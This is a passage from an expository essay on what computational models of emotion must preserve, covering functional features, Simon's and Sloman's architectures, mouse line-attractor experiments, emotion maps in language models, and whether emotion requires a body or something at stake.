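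Persistence means that the state, or its effects, outlasts the cause. After a threat, a person's heart rate and stress hormones can stay high for many minutes. In one experiment that Anderson and Adolphs describe, researchers blew repeated puffs of air at fruit flies, which then stayed unusually active for a time that depended on dopamine. In another, a brief activation of certain neurons made male flies sing for minutes. A number that decays gradually is enough to give a program persistence, and both Kismet and the psychologist's equation for fear contain one. Anderson and Adolphs also suggest that persistence may be a by-product of scaling. A circuit that adds up evidence of danger has to hold a running total, which may remain after the evidence stops.

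A state is not an emotion just because it outlasts its cause, since a burglar alarm also keeps ringing until somebody resets it. This test is hard to apply to moods, because they may have no definite cause. Adolphs and Andler think it is unclear whether spontaneous moods are emotions.

### Generalisation across causes and responses

A state generalises if many different things can cause it and it then affects responses to things that did not cause it. After researchers shook honeybees vigorously, the bees reacted more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell, although the shaking had nothing to do with smells. Similarly, every later noise seems suspicious to the woman in the dark house.

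Learning lets more things cause an emotion. A mouse jumps when it gets a shock, and after a tone has been paired with the shock enough times, the tone alone makes it freeze. In people, a memory or an imagined event can also cause an emotion, even an event nobody has experienced, such as one's own death. The simplest mechanism is a set of detectors that all feed into one variable, which several responses depend on.

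*Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* (Gros, 2021) sketches a program in which a few emotions have very general causes. The program chooses whether to play Go, play chess or chat. After a game, it might rate the game as boring if its estimated chance of winning stayed above, say, 70 per cent throughout, and as challenging if its search kept turning up many promising moves. Neither rule is specific to Go or chess, so both apply to any game of the same general type. The program then adjusts its choices until its mix of satisfaction, challenge and boredom matches a preferred mix, which Gros calls its character.

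Gros describes this framework as rudimentary. Its boredom generalises well across causes but changes only what the program does next. Because the program rates a game only after it has finished, boredom can't make it play carelessly or let its attention wander during the game.

A blink meets only half of what generalisation requires. This reflex can have several causes, such as a puff of air, a bright light or a loud bang, but it doesn't change how the person responds to something else.

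### Coordinated change

When a mammal is afraid, it freezes or runs, its heart beats faster, and it releases stress hormones. In people, at least, attention and memory storage also change. These changes are coordinated only if one state produces them together. They could instead be separate reactions to the same event, and watching the animal won't always show which is happening.

Anderson and Adolphs use the fruit fly's daily clock to explain how an experimenter could tell whether one internal state coordinates several behaviours. When geneticists altered parts of the clock, many of the fly's daily rhythms changed in parallel, whereas altering one output changed only that output's rhythm. Anderson and Adolphs propose the same test for emotion and cite a small cluster of fly neurons that seems to pass it. Switching these neurons on or off altered several kinds of aggressive behaviour in the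 same direction. But coordination isn't sufficient for emotion, because the clock also passes the test and nobody thinks it is an emotion.

The computer scientist Joscha Bach built coordination into MicroPsi, his design for a whole artificial mind. In *A Framework for Emergent Emotions, Based on Motivation and Cognitive Modulators*, Bach (2012) criticises traditional appraisal models for explaining little about how emotion works within an agent's thinking. MicroPsi starts from needs. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), the strength and urgency of the active needs set four parameters that affect processing throughout the system. In lecture slides, Bach (2015) lists the same four under emotional modulation, alongside perception, memory, action selection and motivation. An emotion in this architecture is largely a particular setting of these parameters.

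The woman in the dark house can show how this would work. The numbers below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Parameter | What it sets | Reading in bed | After the creak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | how activated the system is | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Resolution level | how finely the system processes its representations | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Selection threshold | how strong a new urge must be to interrupt the current activity | 0.3 | 0.8 |
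| Securing rate | how far attention goes to the surroundings and not to one's own thoughts | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose she is also thirsty, with an urgency of 0.4. While she was reading, that was enough to send her to the kitchen. After the creak, it is not enough, although a smell of smoke at 0.95 would still be urgent enough to redirect her. Her attention has moved from the story to the staircase. Perception, memory and planning all work on representations, so the drop in resolution affects all three. She takes in the landing quickly but roughly, and may mistake a dressing gown on a hook for a man. She also considers fewer plans, in less detail.

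Such a system has no rule "when afraid, ignore thirst" and needs no variable named "fear". If a programmer reset only the selection threshold, thirst would distract her again but she would still mistake the dressing gown for a man. If the programmer removed the urgent need for safety, all four parameters would return towards their earlier values. The need and its influence on the parameters therefore form the central state by the standard of the fly's clock, and each parameter controls only part of the result.

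*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a proposal for artificial general intelligence, adopts Bach's account and mentions an earlier attempt to implement it in simple agents exploring a simulated three-dimensional world. It describes the approach as crude and oversimplified in some ways, but claims that it adequately explains how emotions connect with the rest of a cognitive system. This claim about the design doesn't establish that frightened people's perception and planning become coarser together in the way the parameters suggest.

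A much smaller version uses a single parameter. ACT-R is a program that psychologists use to simulate human thinking, and it retrieves whichever memory is most active. *Emotion in Cognitive Architecture* (2023) represents arousal as random noise added to those levels of activity. More noise makes the program retrieve the wrong memory more often, which will affect every task that relies on memory and leave other tasks unchanged.

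### Priority over current goals

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, answered critics who said that computer models of thinking left out emotion and pursued only one goal at a time. He accepted that existing programs had these faults and tried to show how to fix them.

He assumed that the mind can do only a few things at once and organises them as goals and subgoals. To get to the 1400 block, a person walks a block, crosses the intersection, and repeats both until she arrives. To walk a block, she steps with her left foot, then her right, and so on. Each routine ends when it has succeeded, when the result is good enough, when time runs out, or when the available methods have failed. Any new goal that comes up in the meantime joins a queue.

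A queue is good enough in a safe environment. It fails when something has to happen by a certain time, because a person who finishes her chapter before attending to a burglar may be too late. Simon concluded that a mind that uses a queue also needs an interrupt system, which must keep watch more or less continuously during the main activity and be able to set that activity aside when something urgent comes up. He identified emotion with this mechanism. In his account, bodily arousal and feelings of emotion follow from the interruption, which reverses the order that William James proposed.

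Simon named three sources of interruption: external events that warn of danger, bodily needs, and associations in memory, as when a thought makes someone anxious. An interruption can set off an elaborate response. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft, for example, carries out a series of useful actions. Simon therefore thought that emotion interrupts behaviour more often than it disrupts it. It disrupts behaviour when an intense stimulus keeps interrupting the person, who then never completes a response to it.

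His theory also makes the testable prediction that emotion should decrease as a situation becomes familiar. A beginner on a bicycle has to keep breaking off a conversation to attend to the road. With practice she takes account of balance and traffic as she rides, so they interrupt her less and she gets less agitated. Simon thought dealing with people is emotionally intense because they are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict them. But people also learn to notice more social signals that call for interruption, so Simon could not predict whether dealing with others becomes more or less emotional overall as someone grows up.

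Adolphs and Andler adopt the idea of the interrupt and illustrate it with an antelope. The antelope uses many mental processes while it grazes, but only the sight of a lion makes it stop grazing and enter an emotional state.

An interrupt needs little machinery. An ordinary computer stops what it is doing to register a key press and then carries on, and nobody considers this an emotion. Hunger is a stronger counterexample. Simon himself described it as a drive that grows with the hours since the last meal and interrupts once it passes a threshold. If the ability to interrupt made a state an emotion, hunger would be one. Some emotions also don't seem to interrupt anything. Simon conceded in a footnote that his theory probably did not explain intense emotion while listening to music, and quiet contentment looks like another exception. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place his proposal among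 what they call conflict theories, in which emotions arise from interruptions and from discrepancies between goals. Such theories fit fear and anger better than contentment.

To give an emotion priority, a model has to let it interrupt the current activity and then protect the response from other interruptions. Suppose a woman is reading when she hears a creak that could be a burglar. In Bach's terms, the threshold has to be low enough for the creak to interrupt her reading, and then high enough to stop thirst from interrupting her response to the creak. Otherwise she would go to get a glass of water while the burglar was still in the house.

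### A flexible link to action

An emotion usually makes some actions more likely without specifying the movements. In Adolphs and Andler's example, fear gives an animal a reason to get away from a predator, but other processes determine which way it turns and how fast it goes, based on the ground, the light and the obstacles. Gros sees an even weaker link between emotion and action. In his view, fear generally directs mental resources to the danger rather than leading directly to flight, because solving the problem is better than running from it if there is a chance to do so.

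Adolphs and Andler call emotions semiflexible because they have a limited range of causes, effects and durations, which learning can partly change. This places emotions between reflexes, which have one kind of input, one kind of output and a short, fixed duration, and deliberate thought, which has no preset limit on any of these. Adolphs and Andler compare emotions to the scripts of early artificial intelligence, which held rules for familiar situations such as eating in a restaurant. People behave differently in a pizzeria and in a grand hotel, but within limits. Critics objected that scripts were too restricted to model thinking in general, but Adolphs and Andler think this restriction makes them suitable for modeling emotion.

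The simplest mechanism with this function would set a goal, such as "get away from that", or change the weights on several possible actions, and another part of the program would work out the details. EMA's coping process works roughly this way, whereas Kismet's turning away from a threatening toy was closer to a reflex.

Moods are again a difficult case, because their link to action can be too weak. A gloomy man may do almost anything, only with less energy and lower expectations. A list of typical actions would model his gloom poorly, whether or not it is an emotion. It would be better to start with how the gloom affects his judgment of his prospects and his memory of past failures.

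### Whether the features admit too much

Each of the seven functions also appears in something that nobody would call emotional. A critic can therefore object that the lists describe control variables in general, meaning any internal quantities a system uses to regulate itself. Anderson and Adolphs themselves think it likely that the features evolved separately, for various purposes, and that the brain combines them to make emotions.

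The natural reply is that a single state must have all the features, so that disturbing it changes them together. A robot with one part that scales, another that persists and a third that interrupts would not qualify. The table applies this reply to five cases. The thermostat in the table runs both a heater and a cooler, and works harder the further the room is from the set temperature.

| | Knee jerk | Thermostat | Fire alarm | Daily clock | Hunger |
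|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Valence | no | barely | no | no | yes |
| Persistence | no | barely | yes | yes | yes |
| Generalisation | no | no | causes only | no | partly |
| Coordinated change | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Priority | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Flexible link to action | no | no | no | partly | yes |

The thermostat responds only to temperature and changes only the temperature, so it lacks both generalisation and coordinated change, and lacking either would be enough to exclude it. The fire alarm in a large building comes closer to meeting these two requirements. Smoke, heat or a person breaking the glass can set it off, and it then sounds the sirens, closes the fire doors and recalls the lifts in the same way every time. The requirement of a flexible link to action most clearly excludes the alarm, because none of the building's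 systems chooses what to do in response to it.

Hunger is much harder to exclude. It gets stronger, is unpleasant, lasts, and interrupts other activities. A hungry person has many ways to get a meal. In fruit flies, hunger even changes perception, since certain dopamine neurons make the taste cells more sensitive to sugar. Hunger falls short mainly in generalisation, because it has few causes and one main remedy. Anderson and Adolphs note that some researchers call hunger a homeostatic emotion. Adolphs and Andler use hunger and pain to argue that feelings can't distinguish emotions from other states, but the functional features don't distinguish them very clearly either. Appraisal might help, since hunger arises mostly from an empty stomach and fear from a judgement about the situation.

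An engineer could also build a machine to satisfy the list, such as a delivery drone with a variable called caution. Gusts of wind, nearby birds, a low battery and a record of a crash in the same courtyard each raise it, and it falls slowly once they have gone. As caution rises, the drone flies more slowly, keeps further from walls, points its camera at whatever is moving and stores more detailed recordings. It also treats an unfamiliar rooftop as more dangerous than it otherwise would. Above a certain level of caution, it postpones the delivery and has to work out for itself how to reduce the risk. A matching variable for favourable conditions makes it go nearer and explore.

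The drone's caution arguably has all seven functions. Adolphs and Andler could accept this result, since they think robots could in principle have emotions. Others will take it as evidence that the list is missing something, perhaps a body or a feeling. But the list can still guide modelling. If the drone's caution rises and falls as a nervous pilot's does, and spreads to other decisions in the same way, an engineer could learn something about the pilot by altering the drone's caution, whether or not the drone has an emotion.

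### Whether any one function is necessary

Most of these functions seem individually unnecessary for a state to count as an emotion. Surprise may have no valence, and contentment need not interrupt anything. Alarm at a near miss on the road may end almost at once, and a fear that was either fully on or fully off would be odd but would still look like fear. Coordinated change is the function most likely to be necessary. If the creak made the woman's heart race but changed nothing else, including her attention and her readiness to act, we would be more likely to say that she had palpitations than that she was afraid. A follower of James might still call it fear if she felt her heart racing.

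Even coordination may require less unity than the reply to the critic assumed. Anderson and Adolphs allow that the features might be spread over several linked brain systems, some of which also have functions unrelated to emotion. In that case, "one state" would have to mean a set of systems that reliably change together, and how closely they were linked would be a matter of degree.

Scarantino also concludes that the everyday category of emotion is too mixed for one theory, and that scientists need one account for intense, brief states found in many species and another for milder, longer ones that depend on language. Adolphs and Andler answer that intensity and duration vary continuously, so a single theory can cover both kinds of state by giving them different values on each. They expect, for example, the brain systems for fear to work over shorter periods than those for sadness.

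On either view, what a model has to preserve depends on which emotion it is meant to model. A program in which fear could not interrupt other processes would lack something essential to fear, though a model of contentment might lose very little without that ability. A model of grief would not need much power to interrupt either, but the grief would have to last for more than a few minutes.

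## The internal structure a model has to preserve

A model with the right functions can still differ from a person in how its parts are related. At least three kinds of relation matter: similarity, transition and causation.

Similarity is the easiest to measure. Most people would say that fear is more like anxiety than pride, and a psychologist can use enough of these judgements to draw a map that places similar emotions close together. The map leaves out transitions from one emotion to another. Fear often turns into relief and relief seldom turns into fear, but the distance between them on the map is the same in both directions. A table of transitions might record that fear turns into relief six times out of ten, but not whether the woman on the landing would feel relieved if she saw the cat, if her heart slowed down, or only if both happened. To answer that, the psychologist needs to know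 the causal wiring, meaning which component acts on which.

### Why valence and arousal are not enough

The best-known map of emotion has valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, represents a person's core affect as a single point that moves around this plane in response to events. A person always has some core affect, much as she always has a body temperature, and it need not be about anything.

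Fear and anger lie close together on the plane, since both are unpleasant and highly aroused. Suppose that, on scales from −1 to 1, fear has a valence of −0.8 and an arousal of 0.8, anger has −0.7 and 0.8, and sadness has −0.8 and −0.4. Fear is then 0.1 from anger and 1.2 from sadness. Now add a third scale for how much control the person feels she has, with fear at −0.7, anger at 0.6 and sadness at −0.6. The distance from fear to anger becomes

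√(0.1² + 0² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.3

which is slightly more than the distance from fear to sadness. These numbers are invented, but Breazeal met the same difficulty when she built Kismet, and added stance to solve it. *A Review of Emotion Recognition Using Physiological Signals* describes a similar remedy by the psychologist Albert Mehrabian, whose third axis runs from submissive to dominant.

The difference also shows up in experiments. In *Effects of temporal properties of facial expressions on the perceived intensity*, one effect on people's judgements appeared for angry faces but not for fearful ones. The two had similar ratings for valence and arousal, so those ratings alone couldn't explain why the effect appeared only for angry faces.

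*The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional* reports that four dimensions are needed to represent what emotion words mean to speakers of three languages: pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability, in order of importance. The analysis used 144 features, covering appraisal, bodily change, expression, readiness to act, experience and attempts at self-control. The usual two-dimensional model of pleasantness and arousal therefore leaves out control, even though it matters more than arousal.

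In Russell's account, valence and arousal are only part of an emotion. He gives the example of Alice, who runs from a bear, squashes a harmless spider and hurries to the airport for fear of missing her flight. He treats each fear as core affect that she attributes to something, together with perception, planning and other processes that are not specific to emotion. A program that stores only valence and arousal, and labels one range of those values "fear", leaves out the attribution and the other processes.

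### Missing dimensions

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) proposes seven families of dimension and justifies each with a pair of emotions that the other six would not distinguish. The right-hand column below applies three of these pairs to the woman in the dark house.

| Pair | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt and shame | whether an act or the whole self is at issue | "I hit my son with a lamp" / "I'm a bad mother" |
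| Fear and anxiety | a present, identified threat or a vague future one | footsteps on the stairs / a sense that the house will never be safe |
| Anger and indignation | a slight to oneself or the breaking of a norm | "He broke into my home" / "Nobody should break into homes" |

If a model has no dimension for whether the self or the act is at issue, it places guilt and shame at the same point. Zare concludes that such a model cannot represent the difference even roughly. Measuring the remaining dimensions more precisely wouldn't help.

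The older programs have gaps of this kind. Ortony et al. define shame by a blameworthy act of one's own, which is guilt by Zare's distinction. EMA labels anything undesirable and uncertain "fear", so it gives the footsteps and the vague dread the same label.

Storing "guilt" and "shame" as two labels, instead of adding another dimension, would distinguish them only in name. As with the list of labelled situations, the programmer would have to write in each consequence by hand, such as that a guilty person is likely to apologise and an ashamed person is likely to hide. Russell might argue that anger and indignation are the same core affect attributed to different things. A model would then still need to distinguish them, but in the process of attribution instead of by their position on the map.

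The table simplifies the pairs. Fear and anxiety, for instance, may also differ in how long they last, and Zare claims only that the other dimensions stay roughly fixed. Zare would also extend the list of dimensions if someone found two emotions that it failed to separate.

Zare's account involves more than dimensions. It treats an emotion as a region and a way of moving through it, not as a fixed point. Zare's working definition of an emotional organisation is a set of states and transitions that depend on context, represent how good or bad things are, and causally influence attention, inference, memory, choice of action or communication. Influencing any one of these is enough, so the definition is easy to satisfy, and a system whose states affected only what it wrote would qualify. Coordinated change is a stricter requirement, because one state must alter several of these processes together.

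### Transitions and attractors

People know a good deal about how emotions follow one another. *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions* uses a task in which participants see two states and rate from 0 to 100 per cent how likely a person is to pass from one to the other. Such ratings agree with transitions recorded in daily life. In *How far in the future can we predict others' affective states?*, Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues (2021) asked sixty-two people about every pair among thirty-seven emotions, over five intervals from fifteen minutes to four days. The ratings became more uncertain as the interval grew. A program that predicts emotions accurately fifteen minutes ahead may therefore be of little use for predicting them days ahead.

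A transition table describes what usually happens, but a psychologist may also want to know where an emotional state goes after something disturbs it. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system returns to after a disturbance. A marble in a bowl returns to a single point at the bottom. In a level gutter, the attractor is the whole line along the bottom, so a marble pushed up the side rolls back down, but one pushed along the gutter stays where it stops.

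In a line attractor, position along the line could represent an emotion's intensity, and the state would persist because nothing pulls it back to the start. Anderson and Adolphs suggested a similar link when they proposed that persistence may be a by-product of scaling. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* found activity of this form in male mice, in a brain region involved in aggression. Its recordings alone could not show whether the neurons there were holding the state or copying it from elsewhere.

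Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by perturbing the system themselves. Their method required holding each mouse's head still, which kept it from fighting, so they had it watch an aggressive male attack intruders instead. Many of the same neurons are active when a mouse fights and when it watches a fight. They recorded these neurons and fitted a statistical model to the activity. The model had one slow dimension, corresponding to the gutter, and one fast dimension at right angles to it.

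The researchers then removed the other mice and used light to activate five neurons at a time, in two-second pulses with twenty seconds between them. When they activated neurons that contributed to the slow dimension, activity climbed with each pulse and did not return to its starting level. It stopped climbing after the third pulse, so the line has an end. When they activated neurons from the fast dimension, activity jumped and then fell back. When they moved the system along the line and then pushed it off sideways, it returned to the place it had reached on the line, not to the starting point. Activating randomly chosen neurons from outside both dimensions produced neither effect.

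The pulses add up because the slow activity fades only partly between them. Its time constant is somewhere between 50 and 200 seconds. If it is 100 seconds, the fraction left after a twenty-second gap is e^(−20/100), or about 0.82. With three pulses of size 1, the total activity left after each successive gap is then 0.82, 1.49 and 2.04. With a time constant of 5 seconds, only about 0.02 of each pulse would be left after the same gap.

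Vinograd and colleagues also activated single neurons and watched the others. About 36 per cent of the pairs they tested within the slow group were clearly connected, but the slow neurons had little effect on the fast ones. The slow activity took longer to fade in mice with stronger connections, and connection strength accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in fading time across eight mice.

The experiment is good evidence that these neurons themselves help to hold the state, but weaker evidence about aggression as a whole, because activating them caused no obvious change in the behaviour of the immobilised mice. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes another line attractor, in female mice, that tracks their readiness to mate. Line attractors seem to be a general way for a brain to hold a variable that comes in degrees, and a program could use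 one to keep a running total of anything.

### Describing the architecture first

The mouse experiment explains how a brain might hold one variable, but not how that variable fits into the rest of a mind. Sloman wants to classify mental states by the architecture that makes them possible. He would describe the whole system first and decide last which states to call "emotions". He compares this to chemistry, where someone who studied only oxides, and ignored their components and the other molecules they react with, would miss important facts about oxides. He hopes for something like a periodic table of minds, though a far more complicated one.

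His own outline has three layers. A reactive layer responds directly to what it detects, and makes the woman jump at the creak. A deliberative layer represents and compares possible sequences of actions, so she can imagine climbing out of the window and decide that the drop is too far. A third layer, which he calls meta-management, observes and controls what goes on inside the system, so she can notice that she has been going over the same thought for ten minutes and tell herself to stop. Fast but relatively crude alarm mechanisms operate across all the layers and can reorganise the whole system before deliberation has finished.

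The outline lets Sloman distinguish states that share a name. A rabbit and a person may both fear a stampede, but the person's fear can include thoughts about what will happen to her children. Similarly, Sloman says a goldfish can't long for its mother. It would need to represent one particular fish, recognise that she is absent and want her back, and adding swimming movements to its repertoire would not give it those abilities. Insects, rabbits and people may all have states that detect a need to avoid harm, but Sloman warns that these states need not share a mechanism in the way that all oxides contain oxygen.

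Grief is a good test of his approach. He treats it as a long-term disposition that mostly lies dormant and takes over a person's attention when something reminds her of the loss, or when nothing else competes for it. A program with one decaying number called "grief" would reproduce the slow fading, but it could not represent why a coat in a wardrobe can bring the grief back after a quiet month.

Sloman's approach also shows a risk of starting from a list of functions. He and Monica Croucher argued in 1981, much as Simon had, that an intelligent robot would need mechanisms for interrupting its current activity. Those mechanisms would make emotional states possible, but he denies that the states are needed for intelligence. Some may be side effects, and may even be a hindrance. If so, a modeller who builds one component for each useful function will leave them out, even though copying the architecture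 might have produced them unplanned.

The scheme is still crude, and Sloman calls his own version for humans too simple to take seriously as a model of a human mind. Researchers also disagree about what to call the layers. Some call any mechanism that selects between two actions deliberative, while Sloman reserves the word for systems that can compare plans.

### Emotion maps in language models

Nobody designed such layers for emotion in language models, but researchers can look for structure in the models' internal activity. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, studied Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. They asked each model to name the emotion in Reddit comments that human raters had already labelled, and recorded its activity at each processing layer. For every pair of emotions, they trained a simple classifier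 to distinguish the two using this activity. They used the classifier's accuracy as the distance between the two emotions, so emotions that were easier to separate were farther apart, and drew a two-dimensional map from these distances.

The maps had a rough V shape, with neutral comments at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative ones along the other. Choi and Weber compared the maps with people's ratings of emotion words for valence and arousal, and shuffled the labels 2,000 times to see how well the maps would match by chance. The match was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of LLaMA's 80. Anthropic's researchers found a similar arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

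The agreement has limits. Choi and Weber built each model's map only from the comments it labelled as the raters had: 19.4 per cent for Gemma, 13.7 per cent for Mistral and 21.3 per cent for LLaMA. They also left out some other models that recognised emotions too poorly. The differences among emotions were spread over many directions, about seventeen in Gemma by one measure, so valence and arousal captured some of the structure but far from all of it.

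In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a map carries over from text to pictures and from one model to another. They used three models that accept both text and pictures: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. Their seven sources of material were three sets of stories, two sets of real faces, and artificial portraits and scenes. To find a direction, or vector, for each of six emotions, they averaged a model's activity over the examples of that emotion, subtracted the average for all six, and removed variation that also appeared with neutral material.

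Xing and colleagues compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Within one model, the vectors for the same emotion from text and from pictures scored only 0.15 to 0.31. The two sets of vectors could still share a structure if one was rotated relative to the other, just as two maps of a country can agree about every distance when one has north at the top and the other has east. The researchers therefore found the rotation that best aligned five of the emotions and applied it to the sixth. For three of the four picture sources, the sixth then scored 0.29 to 0.53, well above the scores for shuffled pairings. For the fourth, a set of real faces, it scored only 0.08 to 0.21.

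The emotion vectors from Ministral and Qwen had a similarity close to zero. Xing and colleagues then showed both models 3,000 ordinary photographs, with no emotion labels, and found the rotation that best matched the two models' activity. This rotation raised the average similarity between the models' emotion vectors for one set of faces to 0.47, and a rotation fitted to neutral faces raised it to 0.70. They also added Ministral's vectors to Qwen's activity while Qwen processed images of faces. This had almost no selective effect without a rotation, but after either rotation it made Qwen more likely to name the matching emotion and less likely to name the others. Vectors combined from the three models also worked in two sizes of a fourth model, Gemma-3, which was not used to make them.

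### An inherited map

These results show that different models arrange emotions in partly similar ways, and that the arrangement affects what they produce. The arrangement is also partly similar to ours, but this similarity doesn't show that the models have something like our emotions. Choi and Weber's human data are ratings of words, and a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing ought to learn how people use emotion words whether or not it has any emotions.

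A man born blind can learn much about how colours relate from conversation, such as that orange lies between red and yellow and that navy is closer to black than to pink. Zare accepts that a language model might learn the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame from text in the same way. Steering doesn't rule this out, because a model uses its representation of fear to predict text about frightened people, so altering that representation will alter the text.

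Xing and colleagues found that changing the source of the stories or pictures altered the relations among emotions more than changing the model did. With one set of faces, disgust was closer to happiness, and fear closer to anger, than with the other sources. The relations found in a model therefore partly reflect the material used to measure them. The rotation fitted to ordinary photographs was successful, which also suggests that the emotion vectors belong to a general system for representing what is in a picture and need no separate emotional mechanism.

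Finding the right transitions in a language model wouldn't settle the matter either, because the model could have learned them from novels, which often describe fear turning into relief. Zare suggests looking for structure that depends on the system's own history and circumstances, and that human emotion concepts in its training text can't fully explain. Zare also regards talk of attractors in present language models as largely figurative. When a language model computes its next piece of text, processing runs in one direction through the layers, so its activity can't settle back after a push as the mouse's neurons did. A loop appears only when the output returns as input.

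An inherited map is still worth studying. A psychologist could use it to predict which emotions people will confuse when they read a short message, and in Barrett's theory, emotion concepts help make up emotion itself. The map models how people think and write about emotion. Whether it also models what fear does to a frightened person depends on how the emotions on the map are connected to the rest of the system.

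### When a different structure does the same work

Structure matters most when a psychologist wants to predict something she hasn't yet observed. Once the woman has seen the cat, the equation for her fear says that it shrinks by a fifth every minute, and it contains no term for her heart. Suppose instead that her fear and her pounding heart sustain each other:

fear next minute = 0.5 × fear now + 0.3 × heart now

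heart next minute = 0.3 × fear now + 0.5 × heart now

If both start at 1, both fall by a fifth every minute, and after three minutes her fear is at 0.51, as before. Watching her fear would therefore not show which model was right. Now suppose she takes a drug that immediately brings her heart to its resting level and keeps it there, so the heart term is zero. The single equation still predicts 0.51 after three minutes, but the pair of equations predicts 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. A follower of James would favor something like the pair, and this experiment could prove him wrong.

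How a system breaks down can distinguish models in the same way. The lasting activity in the mouse's brain could come from something inside each neuron or from neurons that keep one another active. Either would produce the same slow fading in a healthy animal, but weakening the connections would shorten the activity only if the network were responsible. Vinograd and colleagues found that activity also built up in unstimulated slow neurons, which suggests that the network contributes. A model that includes connections can also explain why some mice take longer to settle, whereas a model with a single decaying number needs a different number for each mouse and can't explain the difference.

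A modeller who claims that heart activity and fear sustain each other has to represent both, and how each affects the other, but not the neurons involved. An engineer who only wants a delivery drone to stay cautious for ten minutes after a near miss can use a timer.

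## Whether a body, something at stake and feeling are required

A model needn't have the properties it represents. The two equations in which fear and a pounding heart sustain each other, for example, represent the heart with a number, and the lack of a real heart doesn't count against them. People who say that emotion requires a body, something to lose or conscious feeling are therefore mostly talking about instances of emotion, that is, about what a machine would need to be afraid itself. If they are right, their claim also matters for models, because a model of fear has to represent at least some of what fear consists of.

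### The body

William James defended his theory in 1884 by asking his readers to imagine terror without the feeling of a racing heart, shallow breathing, trembling lips and weak legs. He thought that only a cold judgement of danger would remain. His thought experiment suggests an argument about machines, which James himself did not make:

1. Without any feeling of bodily change, fear would be only a judgement.
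2. A judgement by itself is not an emotion.
3. A computer program has no body whose changes it could feel.
4. So a computer program can't be afraid.

James's theory covers fewer emotions than this argument might suggest. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, quotes him as considering only emotions with "a distinct bodily expression". James accepted that most readers would also believe in pleasures and interests with no obvious effect on the body. Even if the argument works for fear, it doesn't cover mild pleasures such as finishing a crossword.

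The first premise depends on what James could imagine, and someone whose heart has always pounded when she was afraid may be unable to imagine fear without a pounding heart, even if such fear is possible. In 1927 the physiologist Walter Cannon cited experiments against the theory. Animals kept growling and baring their teeth after surgeons had cut most of the nerves between their internal organs and their brains. The organs also change in much the same way in fear, rage and fever, and many people who received adrenaline said only that they felt *as if* they were afraid.

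Spinal injuries provide a similar test in people, because they cut off much of the information the brain receives from the body. Hohmann (1966) interviewed twenty-five injured men and found that many felt less fear and anger than before. Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988) found that people with such injuries still reported intense emotions. The later result counts against the idea that fear requires sensations from most of the body. But a spinal injury spares the face and the vagus nerve, which connects the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, so neither study shows what fear would be like without any bodily feeling.

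The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio revised James's account in *Descartes' Error* (1994). For Damasio, an emotion is mainly a set of bodily responses that the brain sets off after evaluating a situation, and a feeling is the experience of those responses and the thoughts that accompany them. He added that the brain can sometimes use an "as-if body loop", which bypasses the body and puts the brain's map of it into the state a racing heart would have produced. If he is right, an actual racing heart isn't always necessary. But the brain learned this shortcut from a real body, while the number called "heart" in the psychologist's equations was never a measurement of anything.

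Damasio and his colleagues tested the role of the body in decisions with a card game. Two decks paid $100 in play money per card, but penalties led to a net loss of $250 over ten cards. The other two paid $50 per card and, after penalties, gave a net gain of $250 over ten cards. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before they reached for the losing decks, apparently before they could explain why, and then learned to avoid them. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe didn't sweat in advance and kept losing. Damasio took this to show that bodily signals guide choice. Maia and McClelland (2004) later questioned players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so the sweating may have resulted from that knowledge.

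If Damasio is right about the card game, his account supports including the body in a model of human choice. It doesn't show that other systems need a body, since a program that keeps a running average of the payoffs from each deck will also learn to avoid the bad decks.

*The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness* (Turner, 2020) argues that there is an experience of thinking that neither reduces to sensory experience nor depends on it. If so, a machine could be conscious without sensing anything. James could reply that conscious thought about danger is still only the cold judgement he described.

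The third premise doesn't apply to robots. An engineer could build one that speeds up its motors when it detects a threat, measures the heat this produces, and lets the measurement affect what it does next. The robot would have bodily changes and a way of registering them. Anyone who still denies that the robot is afraid must think that fear requires it to feel the heat, or to have a body that is alive or that it could at least lose.

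### Something at stake

Kingson Man and Damasio discuss the last possibility in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). They ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. A chess program plays to win because a programmer made winning its goal, and losing does it no harm. An animal dies unless it keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within certain limits, which it does through processes called homeostasis. In Man and Damasio's account, feelings are how the body's condition appears in the mind, and they are good or bad because some conditions favour survival and others threaten it.

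Man and Damasio propose building robots that have to keep themselves intact. The robots would be deliberately vulnerable, made of soft materials full of sensors. A soft skin can register increasing pressure and a tear as it opens, and the robot could learn to connect this damage with what it saw and heard at the time. Man and Damasio think that under certain conditions such a robot might have something equivalent to feelings, but they do not report having built a robot that feels.

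Their main premises are that a system can have concerns of its own only if things can go well or badly for it, and that things can go well or badly only for a system that might fail to keep itself going. A branch of machine learning already gives programs something that looks like this risk of failure.

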